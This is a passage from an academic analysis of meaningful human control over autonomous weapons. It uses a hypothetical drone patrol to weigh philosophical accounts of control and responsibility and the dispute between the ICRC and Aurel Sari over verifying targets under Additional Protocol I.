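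They also have reason to object to allowing three strikes. In the process Roorda describes, people assess the result of an attack before deciding whether to attack again, but the patrol may attack three times before anyone has looked at what the first strike hit. Keeping that step would require the drones to stop after one strike, send back their images and wait for a new order.

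## The view that control means answering to human reasons

The reasons behind an order can change once the drones are in the air, however well the staff prepare it. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) build their account of control around that possibility in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that people control a system if its behaviour depends on the relevant human reasons and at least one person understands the system well enough to answer for what it does.

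### From guidance control to weapons

The account adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which depends on the process, or mechanism, that led to the action.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations it leads the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting and to act on them. An agoraphobic who sees an injured stranger in the street may know that helping is right but be unable to go outside, so the mechanism fails this condition. The mechanism must also be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that somebody else put there. By contrast, people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because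 they chose to rely on it.

Fischer and Ravizza think people can be responsible for what they do even if ordinary causes fully explain it. This makes their theory useful for thinking about weapons, because handing any decision to a machine might destroy responsibility if responsibility required a special human power to escape causation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its operators, the staff and the rules they follow as parts of the mechanism through which people act.

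### The two conditions

The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are "relevant in the circumstances", and people must be able to show and check that it does. This applies no matter how many people, programs and devices stand between a human being and the final effect.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A television viewer might see Federer win a Wimbledon final without realising that rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's match. If Federer goes on to win this year too, the viewer's belief that he won is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. A weapon can hit the right targets by luck in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.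 It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. If a drone would have fired at any long, warm vehicle, it did not track its commander's reasons, even if it destroyed three launchers and nothing else.

Tracking covers facts as well as purposes. The system has to detect when children are near a target and change what it does in response, because the people in charge have reason not to harm them.

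The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them morally responsible for those effects. The usual illustration is a drunk driver who is in no state to make decisions when the crash happens but is still responsible, because the crash traces back to a sober decision to drink before driving.

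Tracking concerns what the system's behaviour depends on and tracing concerns what somebody understood, so neither condition requires a human to act at a particular time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the claim that control always requires a human decision close to the moment of each attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* likewise holds that an engineer or a policymaker can share in control without acting close to the time the system acts. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, give the example of a vehicle on Mars that obeys a driver on Earth after a delay of about 14 minutes.

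The Mars example is an easier case than the patrol because the driver on Earth can change plans and send a new command, which will reach the vehicle 14 minutes later. The patrol's commander may have no way to send one. The patrol did respond to the reasons the commander had when signing, since a commander who wanted the launchers intact would not have sent it. But the reasons "relevant in the circumstances" of a strike are those that hold when the drone fires. An advance decision can therefore satisfy tracking only if later reasons can still affect the drones, or if no important new reasons will arise.

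### A ceasefire, a surrender and a column of refugees

The drones cannot detect a ceasefire. The launchers look the same as before, so the patrol would continue to attack them even with better cameras. If the staff know before launch when the ceasefire will start, they can program the time in. Otherwise the drones need a radio receiver and somebody on duty to recall them.

Because the enemy may jam the radio, it would be safer to let the drones fire only if they have received a valid permission within the past hour. If a ceasefire begins in hour 30, the original order leaves the drones free to attack for another 42 hours, whereas an hourly permission would expire within an hour. However, the enemy could then stop the patrol from firing by jamming the radio.

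When a crew surrender, the new reason is visible at the scene but unknown at headquarters, so nobody there would know to use a recall system. The drones would need either software that reliably recognises surrender from the air at night or an operator who sees each target before the strike. Someone would also have to plan the drones' response in advance, because the law protects the crew but not the launcher, and the right response may be to wait until the crew have walked clear and then destroy the vehicle.

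The arrival of refugees changes the odds the commander relied on. In the earlier example, the drones would match on average 3.6 launchers and two of the 200 lorries. If another 600 lorries arrive carrying refugees, the average number of false matches rises to eight, and more than two-thirds of all matches are lorries. A drone examining one vehicle could not detect this change, because each lorry looks no more like a launcher than before. The commander could act on it, but only if someone reported the refugees and the link to the drones was working.

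If refugees stopped beside a real launcher, an infrared camera could count the people nearby, and the drone could hold fire if there were more than a set number. But somebody would have to choose that number in advance, without knowing whether the launcher would be empty or about to fire on a town.

Instructions about when to stop and ask could help with some of these changes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes such "escalation triggers" for AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its example is an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students who need supervision, a problem nobody could see from a single refusal. Similarly, the patrol's drones could have instructions to hold fire and report back once they have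 counted twice the expected traffic. The refugees would probably set off this trigger, but the ceasefire or the surrender would not.

People can also arrange the surroundings so that the hard cases do not arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention separate lanes that keep self-driving cars away from cyclists. Their point supports the ICRC's preference for areas without civilians. Drones in an empty desert don't need to respond to refugees, because none will come, but they still need to respond if a ceasefire begins or a crew surrenders.

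As the commander wrote it, the order fails the tracking condition in all three cases. It fails even if there is no ceasefire, nobody surrenders and no refugees arrive, because tracking depends on what the drones would do if the reasons changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that the robotic weapons of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. They allow that future weapons might be, in the right kind of operation.

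### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human and relevant, but leaves open whose they must be. A weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. In their view, the attack satisfies both conditions because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable. Meaningful human control is necessary for acceptable use, but not sufficient.

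The reasons a weapon should respond to can also conflict. The commander may want every launcher destroyed, the law forbids excessive civilian harm, and the designer may have programmed the drones to avoid every clinic on a map. If a launcher is parked beside a clinic that closed last year but is still on the map, a drone that holds fire responds to the designer's reason but not the commander's, and protects no patients.

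Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to resolve such conflicts by ranking reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. A proximal reason is simple and close to the act, such as a driver's intention to brake. A distal reason is more general and further removed, such as a plan to get home safely or a traffic law. They suggest one possible policy, in which the system follows the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a tired driver tries to go past the scene of an accident, but the car pulls over because the legal duty to help outranks the wish to get home.

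Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the ranking to explain why a human with a working brake may still lack meaningful control. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the crash killed the driver. The car would have obeyed the brake pedal, so it responded to the driver's proximal intentions. But nobody had designed it to serve the driver's general aim of arriving safely, for example by slowing to a stop when the driver ignored its warnings. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control. That conclusion helps defend standing authorisations, in which a commander supplies a plan and a description but never forms an intention to hit a particular vehicle. Similarly, a train passenger plans to reach a city without deciding when the train should brake.

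In the patrol case, the two rules would make the law override the commander's wish to destroy a launcher, but they would not always give such a sensible result. A government's aim of winning the war is more general than a rule about clinics and yet should not override it, so a reason's generality does not settle how much authority it should have. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that other policies are possible and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

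Another question is whether the drones should follow the commander's beliefs or the facts. A commander who has not heard about the refugees still wants the patrol to continue, although their presence is a strong reason to stop it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a proposal that systems should track only the reasons that actually count for or against an action. That seems right for the refugees, but Kozlovski doubts that it works everywhere and asks whether a self-driving car should refuse to take a gambler to a casino. For weapons, the proposal also requires somebody to find out the facts and get them to the drones in time.

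### What the person who signed had to understand

Tracing demands a lot of the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general would have to consider the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether it can comply with the law where it will be used. The general would also need to know whether the mission calls for closer supervision, whether the staff could deactivate the weapon at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this just because a procedure tells them to.

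*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) similarly holds that operators must know a system is reliable and suited to its context. It compares the user of a weapon to an archer. A novice may want to hit the bullseye but lacks the skill to guide the arrow there, and shoots without considering the conditions. The patrol's commander must know, among other things, how often lorries match the target profile, how many lorries use the roads, whether a recall would get through jamming, and what the drones cannot recognise, such as a surrender. An advance control directive like the one Devitt proposes could give these facts to whoever signs.

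At least one person must have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, even if no one intends misuse. The patrol would be in this position if its engineers knew that a cargo of pipes resembles launch tubes and its commander did not.

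The tracing condition becomes harder to apply if the commander moves to another post on the second day and a drone fires on the third. Read literally, the condition may still be met, because someone involved in the deployment understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing should ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as identify someone to blame afterwards. After changing posts, the commander can no longer recall the drones.

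Van den Hoven's earlier argument about airline pilots suggests what a successor should do. Before pilots rely on an aircraft's automatic systems, they must check that those systems will let them do what they ought to do. Otherwise they may be responsible for getting trapped in a situation they can no longer control. The designers must make that check possible. An officer who takes over the patrol should likewise learn what the drones may attack, test the recall link, and either adopt the order or end it. If the drones keep their authority to fire through the handover and nobody briefs the new officer, the only person who understood the order can no longer stop it.

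### Criminal law when nobody chose the victim

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. He argued that if the makers and users cannot predict what such a machine will do, they lack the control that would make it fair to hold them responsible. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could justly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death.

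The patrol fits Matthias's description only loosely, because its target profile is fixed and the staff can measure how often it is wrong. The commander can't predict which lorry a drone will hit but can know that it may well hit one.

Criminal law does not generally require an accused person to have chosen the victim. Someone who leaves a bomb in a market may be guilty of murder without having picked out anyone there. Guilt usually depends on the person's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for most crimes. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A commander who believed the drones would hit only launchers therefore has a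 strong defence to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians.

That defence is weaker if the commander knew the error rates. Suppose four launchers and 200 civilian lorries arrive in random order, and the drones attack the first three matches. The chance of hitting at least one lorry is about 70 per cent. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read "will occur" to mean virtual certainty, and 70 per cent is well short of that.

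The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, holding that a wilful attack on civilians can include a reckless one. Under that test, a commander who knew the figures and sent the patrol anyway would be at greater risk of conviction. If the commander knowingly kept the same profile through ten 72-hour periods, the chance of hitting at least one lorry would exceed 99.9 per cent, which is close to certainty even on the stricter reading.

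Launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive incidental harm is a separate war crime. It would be the natural charge if a strike on a real launcher killed a family beside it. But the commander did not know about the family when signing the order, and commanders who authorise attacks in advance will often lack this kind of knowledge. The position changes if somebody learns of the danger later and could still intervene. An officer who sees footage of a destroyed lorry and still leaves the drones free to make two more strikes can no longer claim to have trusted the profile.

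Command responsibility makes military commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. The doctrine could apply to a general who let the patrol's commander issue criminal orders, but not to that commander merely because a drone hit the wrong vehicle. Extending it to drones would mean treating a weapon as a soldier, the kind of analogy Crootof warns against.

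The Yugoslavia tribunal ruled in 2003 that command responsibility does not cover crimes that subordinates committed before the commander took over. The patrol's new officer could not rely on that ruling, because the drone fires after the handover. But even with a new commander, a prosecutor would still have to show that a human subordinate had committed a crime.

### Replies to the responsibility gap

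One reply is that the law already recognises many wrongful deaths for which no one has committed a crime. A soldier who honestly and reasonably mistakes a lorry for a launcher may kill the driver without committing a war crime, and few people conclude that armies should stop using soldiers. The comparison is weaker when it comes to investigating the death, because the soldier looked at the lorry and can be questioned about what they saw, while the person who authorised the weapon may not have seen the target.

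Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that responsibility gaps come partly from bad design and training, so institutions can prevent them. An army could refuse to deploy a weapon until a named person meets both parts of the tracing condition. This rule would make recklessness easier to prove, since the commander could not plead ignorance of the weapon's limits. It would not make every mistake a crime, and they don't suggest that it should.

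Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. They argue that a person in charge of an AI agent owes an explanation for harms within their role even if they did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues adopt co-author Kiener's reply that an earlier chance to take precautions also counts. This reply suits a standing authorisation because the commander's only opportunity may be to take precautions before launch. The lorry driver's family could demand to know why the commander accepted that profile on those roads, and the commander could not adequately answer by saying that they did not choose the driver.

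Under this account, several people can each be fully answerable, so the engineers' answerability would not reduce the commander's. But Baum and colleagues developed it for a single person in charge, and say it needs further work to cover several decision-makers or an institution in charge. A military chain of command involves both. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want more than an explanation from their "accountability attractor", who must be open to criminal punishment. The state may owe compensation for unlawful acts by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty. That would help the driver's family, but it would not meet Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirement.

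### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing do not specify what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that designers could work towards. Their examples are self-driving cars and software for hiring staff, but each property has a counterpart in the patrol.

1. People define the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within them. Drones may be able to fly over a market town, but the order can still exclude it.
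2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. This fails if the commander thinks "launcher" means a working launcher and the drones also count wrecks.
3. People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should carry more responsibility than they have authority, or more authority than they have ability to use. An officer who must answer for the patrol but cannot recall it fails this test from the moment of launch.
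4. Explicit links connect what the system does to decisions by people who knew they were morally responsible. The commander should understand that responsibility when signing, and an investigator should be able to work back from a strike to the people who chose the profile, the area and the hours.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth property may demand more than the original tracing condition. An army could meet much of this demand with good records. The first property is harder to satisfy because people disagree about moral limits and cannot express all of them as numbers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect these limits to remain blurred, and say that checking whether a system respects them requires deliberation rather than a simple yes-or-no answer.

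### Whether anyone can measure the conditions

The tracking condition requires responsiveness that people can demonstrate and verify. Staff can verify part of it by testing the profile on lorries, sending a recall through jamming, or adding simulated refugees to a practice mission. These tests cover only the changes that somebody thought to include. They also don't settle how reliable the responses must be, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no general threshold. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on, though they note that researchers are trying to make it practical.

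Kozlovski's criticism would apply even if testing were perfect. Reasons often show neither that one option is better than another nor that the two are equally good. Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages, in which an officer must weigh justice against speed and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could give each consideration a score and calculate an answer, but there may be no real unit in which to score them. Kozlovski thinks Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's ranking of reasons has this problem if it requires a numerical value for each reason.

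The patrol would face the same difficulty if a drone found a launcher preparing to fire on a town while two families sheltered nearby. Careful commanders might disagree about whether to strike, so no test could score the drone's choice as correct. The objection is weaker in clear cases. Nobody needs a scale of reasons to see that a drone should stop attacking once a ceasefire begins, and staff can test whether it does.

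Close cases also make tracing harder. A log might record that the drone fired because the vehicle's outline and heat matched the profile. That would show that the drone had not fired for an obviously bad reason, such as the vehicle's colour, but not why destroying the launcher justified the danger to the families. The commander could not explain that either without having considered a case like theirs.

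Systems could detect such cases and pass them to a person, a possible remedy that Kozlovski leaves to future research. Kozlovski warns that if these cases are common, a system that does not decide them itself may be of little use. On the patrol, passing a case to a person requires a working link and an operator on duty. If either were missing, the drone would have to hold fire, and the launcher might fire on the town.

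## Whether a target can be verified before it exists

Somebody must establish that a vehicle is a launcher before anyone can weigh the value of destroying it against the danger to families sheltering beside it. Nobody disputes that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but SIPRI (2023) notes that the interpretation of its rules for these weapons remains partly unclear or disputed. The main dispute about checking targets is over timing. The ICRC holds that commanders must make their legal assessments when they activate the weapon. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that they cannot complete those assessments then because there is no target yet to assess.

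### The duty and its four parts

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack or decide to launch it to do "everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and that no other rule in the protocol forbids the attack. The British military manual, which Sari cites, extends this duty beyond senior officers, even to a single soldier who opens fire without orders, because the test is whether a person has any discretion over the attack.

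Attackers must try to verify a target, but the duty does not require them to be right. An early draft of the rule would have obliged them to "ensure" that they had identified military objectives, but negotiators rejected this as unrealistic. Attackers must still keep trying until the attack. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing an object against current intelligence even after it is on an approved target list.

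Sari divides verification into four parts:

1. Gathering information about the possible target and the wider situation.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is, including whether it is out of date.
3. Legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the target meets the legal definition of a military objective.
4. Individuation, which means confirming that the object the attackers are about to hit is the one they have assessed.

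If the target is a bridge, staff can complete most of the verification before an aircraft takes off, and the crew then only have to confirm that it is the right bridge. The patrol's commander can study the area and decide that rocket launchers are military objectives, but cannot single out a vehicle that nobody has seen. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari points out that the legal status of rocket launchers as a class does not establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van.

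The argument assumes that the duty concerns concrete objects, and there is good evidence for that. A 1958 draft required attackers to identify the particular objectives. Under the United States manual, attackers are to confirm that the person or object is the intended target. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal did not accept that the character of the zones made attacks there lawful. They looked at whom the forces had targeted in specific incidents. This evidence supports the view that each object needs checking, but none of it deals with a weapon that selects its own targets, so it does not show whether a machine may do the checking.

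### Why the ICRC requires the judgement at activation

The ICRC reasons that people must apply the law because states and armed groups are abstractions. It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. Since nobody intervenes once the weapon is active, people must make these judgements beforehand, for every possible strike in the area and period in which it is active.

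The ICRC finds support in the 1996 mine protocol, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply when soldiers lay a mine, before a vehicle sets it off.

Sari agrees that the commander can describe a class of targets in advance. The objection is that this does not identify any particular target, so the duty to verify continues after the weapon is activated. If nobody sees the target before the strike, the weapon must complete the verification.

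In a shorter article for the Lieber Institute, Sari also finds a tension in the ICRC's position. The ICRC wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the attack begins when the weapon is activated, the whole patrol is part of the attack, and someone or something must evaluate new information for up to 72 hours. Sari concludes that the machine must do this. That is correct for the patrol as the commander ordered it, but a crew could do it for a supervised weapon, and the ICRC wants weapons to allow such monitoring.

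### Recognising a radar and recognising a vehicle

Sari compares two weapons to show how people and machines might share the work. The Harpy searches an area for radar signals that match its library. The other weapon, an imagined configuration modelled on the SPICE-250 bomb, searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Configuration modelled on the SPICE-250 |
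|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People build the signal library and set the search area; the weapon detects signals | People build the target profiles and set the search area; the weapon finds candidate vehicles with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set how certain a match must be; the weapon tests each signal | People set how certain a match must be; the weapon tests each vehicle against features it has learned |
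| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon later changes its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon, when a signal matches | The weapon, which also ranks the matches and tracks the one it has chosen |

In both cases, people decide what kinds of object are lawful targets, and the weapon identifies objects of those kinds. The Harpy's identification is easier to trust because the signal it detects also defines the class of target. The Harpy also dives as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to track one object among several.

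The second weapon relies on visual features that usually go with a self-propelled gun, such as a long barrel and a tracked chassis. These features are only proxies, because a vehicle that isn't a gun, such as a tracked crane, might have similar ones. The weapon may also have learned an irrelevant feature, like the image classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. A match is therefore only evidence that the object is a self-propelled gun, and the strength of that evidence depends on which features the weapon learned.

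Further mistakes can arise as time passes. If the chosen gun drives behind a barn and a lorry comes out, the weapon must not apply its earlier finding about the gun to the lorry. Sari adds that if the weapon adjusts its own profiles or required level of certainty, it becomes hard to say whether it is applying the human legal judgement or changing it.

Another difficulty with leaving the reliability assessment to a weapon that uses visual features is that a match score measures only how closely a vehicle resembles a launcher. How often a match is right also depends on what other vehicles are present. When the refugees' lorries arrived in the earlier example, the share of matches that were launchers fell from about 64 per cent to about 31 per cent, but the drones' match scores would not have changed. This is less of a problem for the Harpy, because ordinary traffic does not transmit air-defence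 radar signals.

### Proportionality when the surroundings are unknown

Picking out each target perfectly would still not show whether a strike was proportionate, because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage both depend on the target and its surroundings. Sari therefore argues that the proportionality rule applies only once there is a specific target. If the weapon selects the target, there is no specific target until after activation.

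The same is true of Article 57(3). When attackers can choose between several objectives that offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack they expect to endanger civilians least. A weapon that ranks several matching vehicles makes that choice. If it puts the clearest match first, it might attack a gun beside a school instead of an equally useful one in a field.

The proportionality rule can apply before a target exists, so Sari goes too far in treating it as inapplicable until then. The rule forbids launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and people can form expectations about targets they have not identified. A commander who sends armed drones to hunt launchers in a crowded town can expect excessive harm without knowing which street a launcher will be in. Sari does insist that the rule still binds planners, whenever it starts to apply. It makes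 more sense to let the forecast at activation rule out some missions, even though it cannot show that every strike will be proportionate.

### Three ways to finish the judgement

Planners who have to comply with duties that arise after activation have three options, according to Sari.

They can bring a person back in by having the drone send images of a possible launcher to an operator and wait. This would satisfy the ICRC as well as Sari, since a human would judge the actual vehicle and whatever the images show around it. Sari's main concern is speed, and the Lieber Institute article calls this option "operationally self-defeating". That is fair for missile defence, where the crew may have five seconds, but much less convincing for a launcher that will stay under its netting for half an hour. A more serious problem for the patrol is that the enemy may jam the drone's link to the operator.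 The commander's order would also change, authorising a search and leaving each attack to the operator.

If planners instead automate the judgement, an AI system must make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current systems cannot do this. Better sensors and software could help a drone count the people near a launcher, but somebody would still have to decide how many deaths destroying the launcher could justify.

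The remaining option is to have the drone break off its attack whenever a strike might harm civilians. This is the least technically demanding option because the drone doesn't have to calculate whether destroying a launcher would justify the expected civilian deaths. But the proportionality rule also covers damage to civilian objects, so the drone would have to break off near a barn or a parked car as well. An enemy who learned this could protect every launcher by parking it next to a house. The drone would also have to detect the civilians and objects it must avoid, and an infrared camera may not show a family in a cellar. This option works best in open country, where civilians and civilian objects are fewest.

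The patrol's commander could combine the first and last options. The drones would attack launchers in open ground by themselves and send every other case to an operator. If the link failed, they would hold fire in those cases. Some launchers would escape, but the army would not rely on a machine to weigh a family's lives against a military gain.

### What counts as one attack

The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. This definition does not settle when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, or whether three strikes by one patrol count as three attacks. As Sari recounts, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) discuss several possible starting points: when the weapon is activated, when it identifies something as a potential target, and when it selects that target for the use of force.

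Suppose first that the whole patrol is one attack. The commander then makes a single judgement about its combined effects, so low civilian harm at some targets can offset serious harm at another. Imagine that the drones will find two launchers in empty fields and a third in a courtyard, where a strike would probably kill 12 civilians. The law sets no number, but suppose that a reasonable commander could accept at most four civilian deaths per launcher. The three strikes together would just meet that limit, with 12 deaths for three launchers, even though the courtyard strike would clearly be unlawful if judged separately.

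The ICRC rules out most of this averaging by treating each strike as an attack. It allows a limited exception for concerted strikes, such as loitering weapons sent against radars as part of an assault on an enemy's air defences. Destroying one radar may give a greater military advantage if the others are also destroyed, so the attacker may consider the wider operation when judging the advantage of each strike. Three launchers that form one battery might also qualify, but three that happen to cross the same area would not.

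The ICRC also dates each of these attacks from the weapon's activation, so the strike on the second night legally began before the launcher had entered the area, and on the first day nobody could have said how many attacks were under way. This is odd, but less so when compared with mines, because soldiers who lay a mine also perform the last human act before an explosion that may never happen.

Others hold that the attack begins with the strike. Sari cites Diego Mauri's view that a weapon attacks when it releases force against a selected target. He also cites Jonathan Kwik's observation that treating each firing as an attack would essentially rule out autonomous systems. If people had to make the legal judgement for each firing when it happened, an unsupervised weapon could never comply. Sari avoids that result by allowing the weapon to do some of the work the judgement requires.

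The unit of attack therefore affects what the commander has to judge, but changing it would not give the commander the missing information. Even if the whole patrol counted as one attack, nobody would have checked the vehicle that the drone found on the second night.

### An unlawful order or a delegated task

If Sari is right that verification is not complete until it reaches the concrete object, the consequences depend on whether only people may make the legal determinations. If so, nobody can finish verifying a target that an unsupervised weapon selects. Every standing authorisation for such a weapon would then be unlawful, even in an empty desert, and so would launching a Harpy at a radar that nobody has found. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept a similar conclusion because they think machines cannot exercise the discretion that the law requires, but the ICRC and most states do not accept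 it.

Sari uses that as an argument against reserving every legal determination to people. The argument has some weight, because state practice matters in interpreting a treaty, but it shows mainly that states do not want the restrictive reading. Sari's textual argument is more direct. Article 57 imposes the duty on people who plan or decide upon attacks, and it does not forbid them to rely on a machine to fulfil that duty. On this reading, the drone takes over the task but the legal duty stays with the commander and staff, who would breach it if they relied on a drone they had reason to think could not do the task.

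When in doubt, attackers must presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, argues that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" clearly refer to human thinking. Sari replies that a drone complies with the presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence score for a match is too low. That works for doubts that lower the score. But a soldier might also become doubtful on seeing washing hung along the side of a supposed launcher, which could leave the drone's score unchanged.

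The required level of certainty is also disputed. According to Sari, the Norwegian manual requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks no fixed figure is right, because the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage and on the danger of a mistake. This is sensible for human attackers, who may accept more doubt about a vehicle that seems ready to fire on a town than about one parked in a wood. But it creates a problem for delegation if the staff give the drones a single threshold before launch, because the drones would then need the same certainty in both cases.

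Sari limits what commanders may delegate, because they must still do everything feasible to verify targets. Other things being equal, people must take part if they can verify a target with more confidence than the machine. Sari allows an exception when the military disadvantage of involving people would far outweigh any protection they could add. The weapon could then perform all four parts, provided that it can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians.

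The UN expert group's drafts did not decide between the two positions. The June 2026 version called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". In an article for the Lieber Institute, Sari explains that this could mean that a person must answer for the assessment, or that only a person may make it. He argues that only the first meaning is tenable. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN (2026) transcript. In another UN transcript, Turkey's delegate agrees to join the consensus on the understanding that the report's elements neither create new legal obligations nor change existing ones. The report is therefore weak evidence of what Article 57 already requires.

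### The ICRC's best reply

The ICRC could answer that a commander can sometimes know that a weapon's target will be lawful without knowing which object it will hit. Suppose staff have established that no civilian vehicle is in a stretch of desert and that none can reach it within six hours. They have not found a launcher, but they know that any vehicle there that matches the target profile during those hours will belong to the enemy's forces. The weapon still selects the individual target, but a mistake would probably mean hitting a military lorry instead of a launcher. The commander would mainly have to exclude specially protected objects, such as army ambulances.

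This reply explains why the ICRC considers its limits on area, time and civilian presence so important. With those limits, a judgement about the whole area can replace a judgement about each vehicle. This differs from the reasoning about zones that the judges rejected in Milošević's case, because his forces were attacking places where civilians lived, while the staff in the desert have checked that there are no civilians.

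The ICRC can also answer part of the charge of inconsistency. Its rule against classifying objects as military objectives by sweeping or anticipatory judgements seems to rule out any standing authorisation, but the ICRC makes an exception, "to some extent", for objects that are military by nature. A commander may therefore decide in advance that launchers are lawful targets, although a launcher can lose that status, for example by becoming a wreck. The exception does not allow anyone to assume that a particular vehicle is a launcher.

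Sari's claim that nobody can fully verify a target at activation is therefore literally correct. But it matters less in the empty desert, where almost nothing depends on the weapon's final check, than on a road that civilians use, where that check may be the only thing protecting a lorry driver.

### Applying both positions to the patrol

The ICRC would reject the order as the commander signed it. The staff can expect civilian lorries to trigger strikes, so they cannot conclude, when the weapon is activated, that every possible strike will be lawful.

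On Sari's view, the order might also be unlawful, but for a different reason. It does not provide for an operator, although the drones can send pictures and an operator could check each vehicle whenever the link works and there is time. An operator with a clear picture could probably reject most of the lorries, so the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets would require the commander to use an operator.

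If jamming makes human checks impossible, whether the patrol can be allowed depends on how well the drones themselves verify targets. With the original profile, about 64 per cent of matches are launchers. That might pass a test of "more likely than not", but it is hard to call reasonable certainty, because more than one match in three is a lorry. Adding the second sensor from the earlier example raises the share of launchers to about 94 per cent. Sari's approach could allow the patrol at that level, if destroying the launchers mattered enough and the drones broke off attacks near civilians.

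The ICRC's answer is less clear in this improved case. The profile and the second sensor together would match an average of 0.2 lorries per patrol, so at least one lorry would match in about 18 per cent of patrols. If "all possible strikes" must be lawful, the patrol does not meet the requirement. If the commander need only exclude mistakes that they could reasonably expect, much depends on whether a mistake with a chance of nearly one in five qualifies. The question would not arise under the ICRC's proposed treaty limits, which would keep the patrol out of any area with civilian traffic.

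## How governments separate a chosen target from a class of targets

The ICRC and Sari disagree over whether people must judge the target or may leave that last step to the weapon. Governments already classify weapons by who takes that step. If a person has chosen the targets, official texts generally do not treat the weapon as autonomous, so the special rules for autonomous weapons do not apply. A commander might therefore avoid those rules by describing the launcher patrol as an attack on a chosen group of vehicles.

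### The American directive

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets after activation without further operator action. Sari notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a program cannot make the selection for a semi-autonomous weapon.

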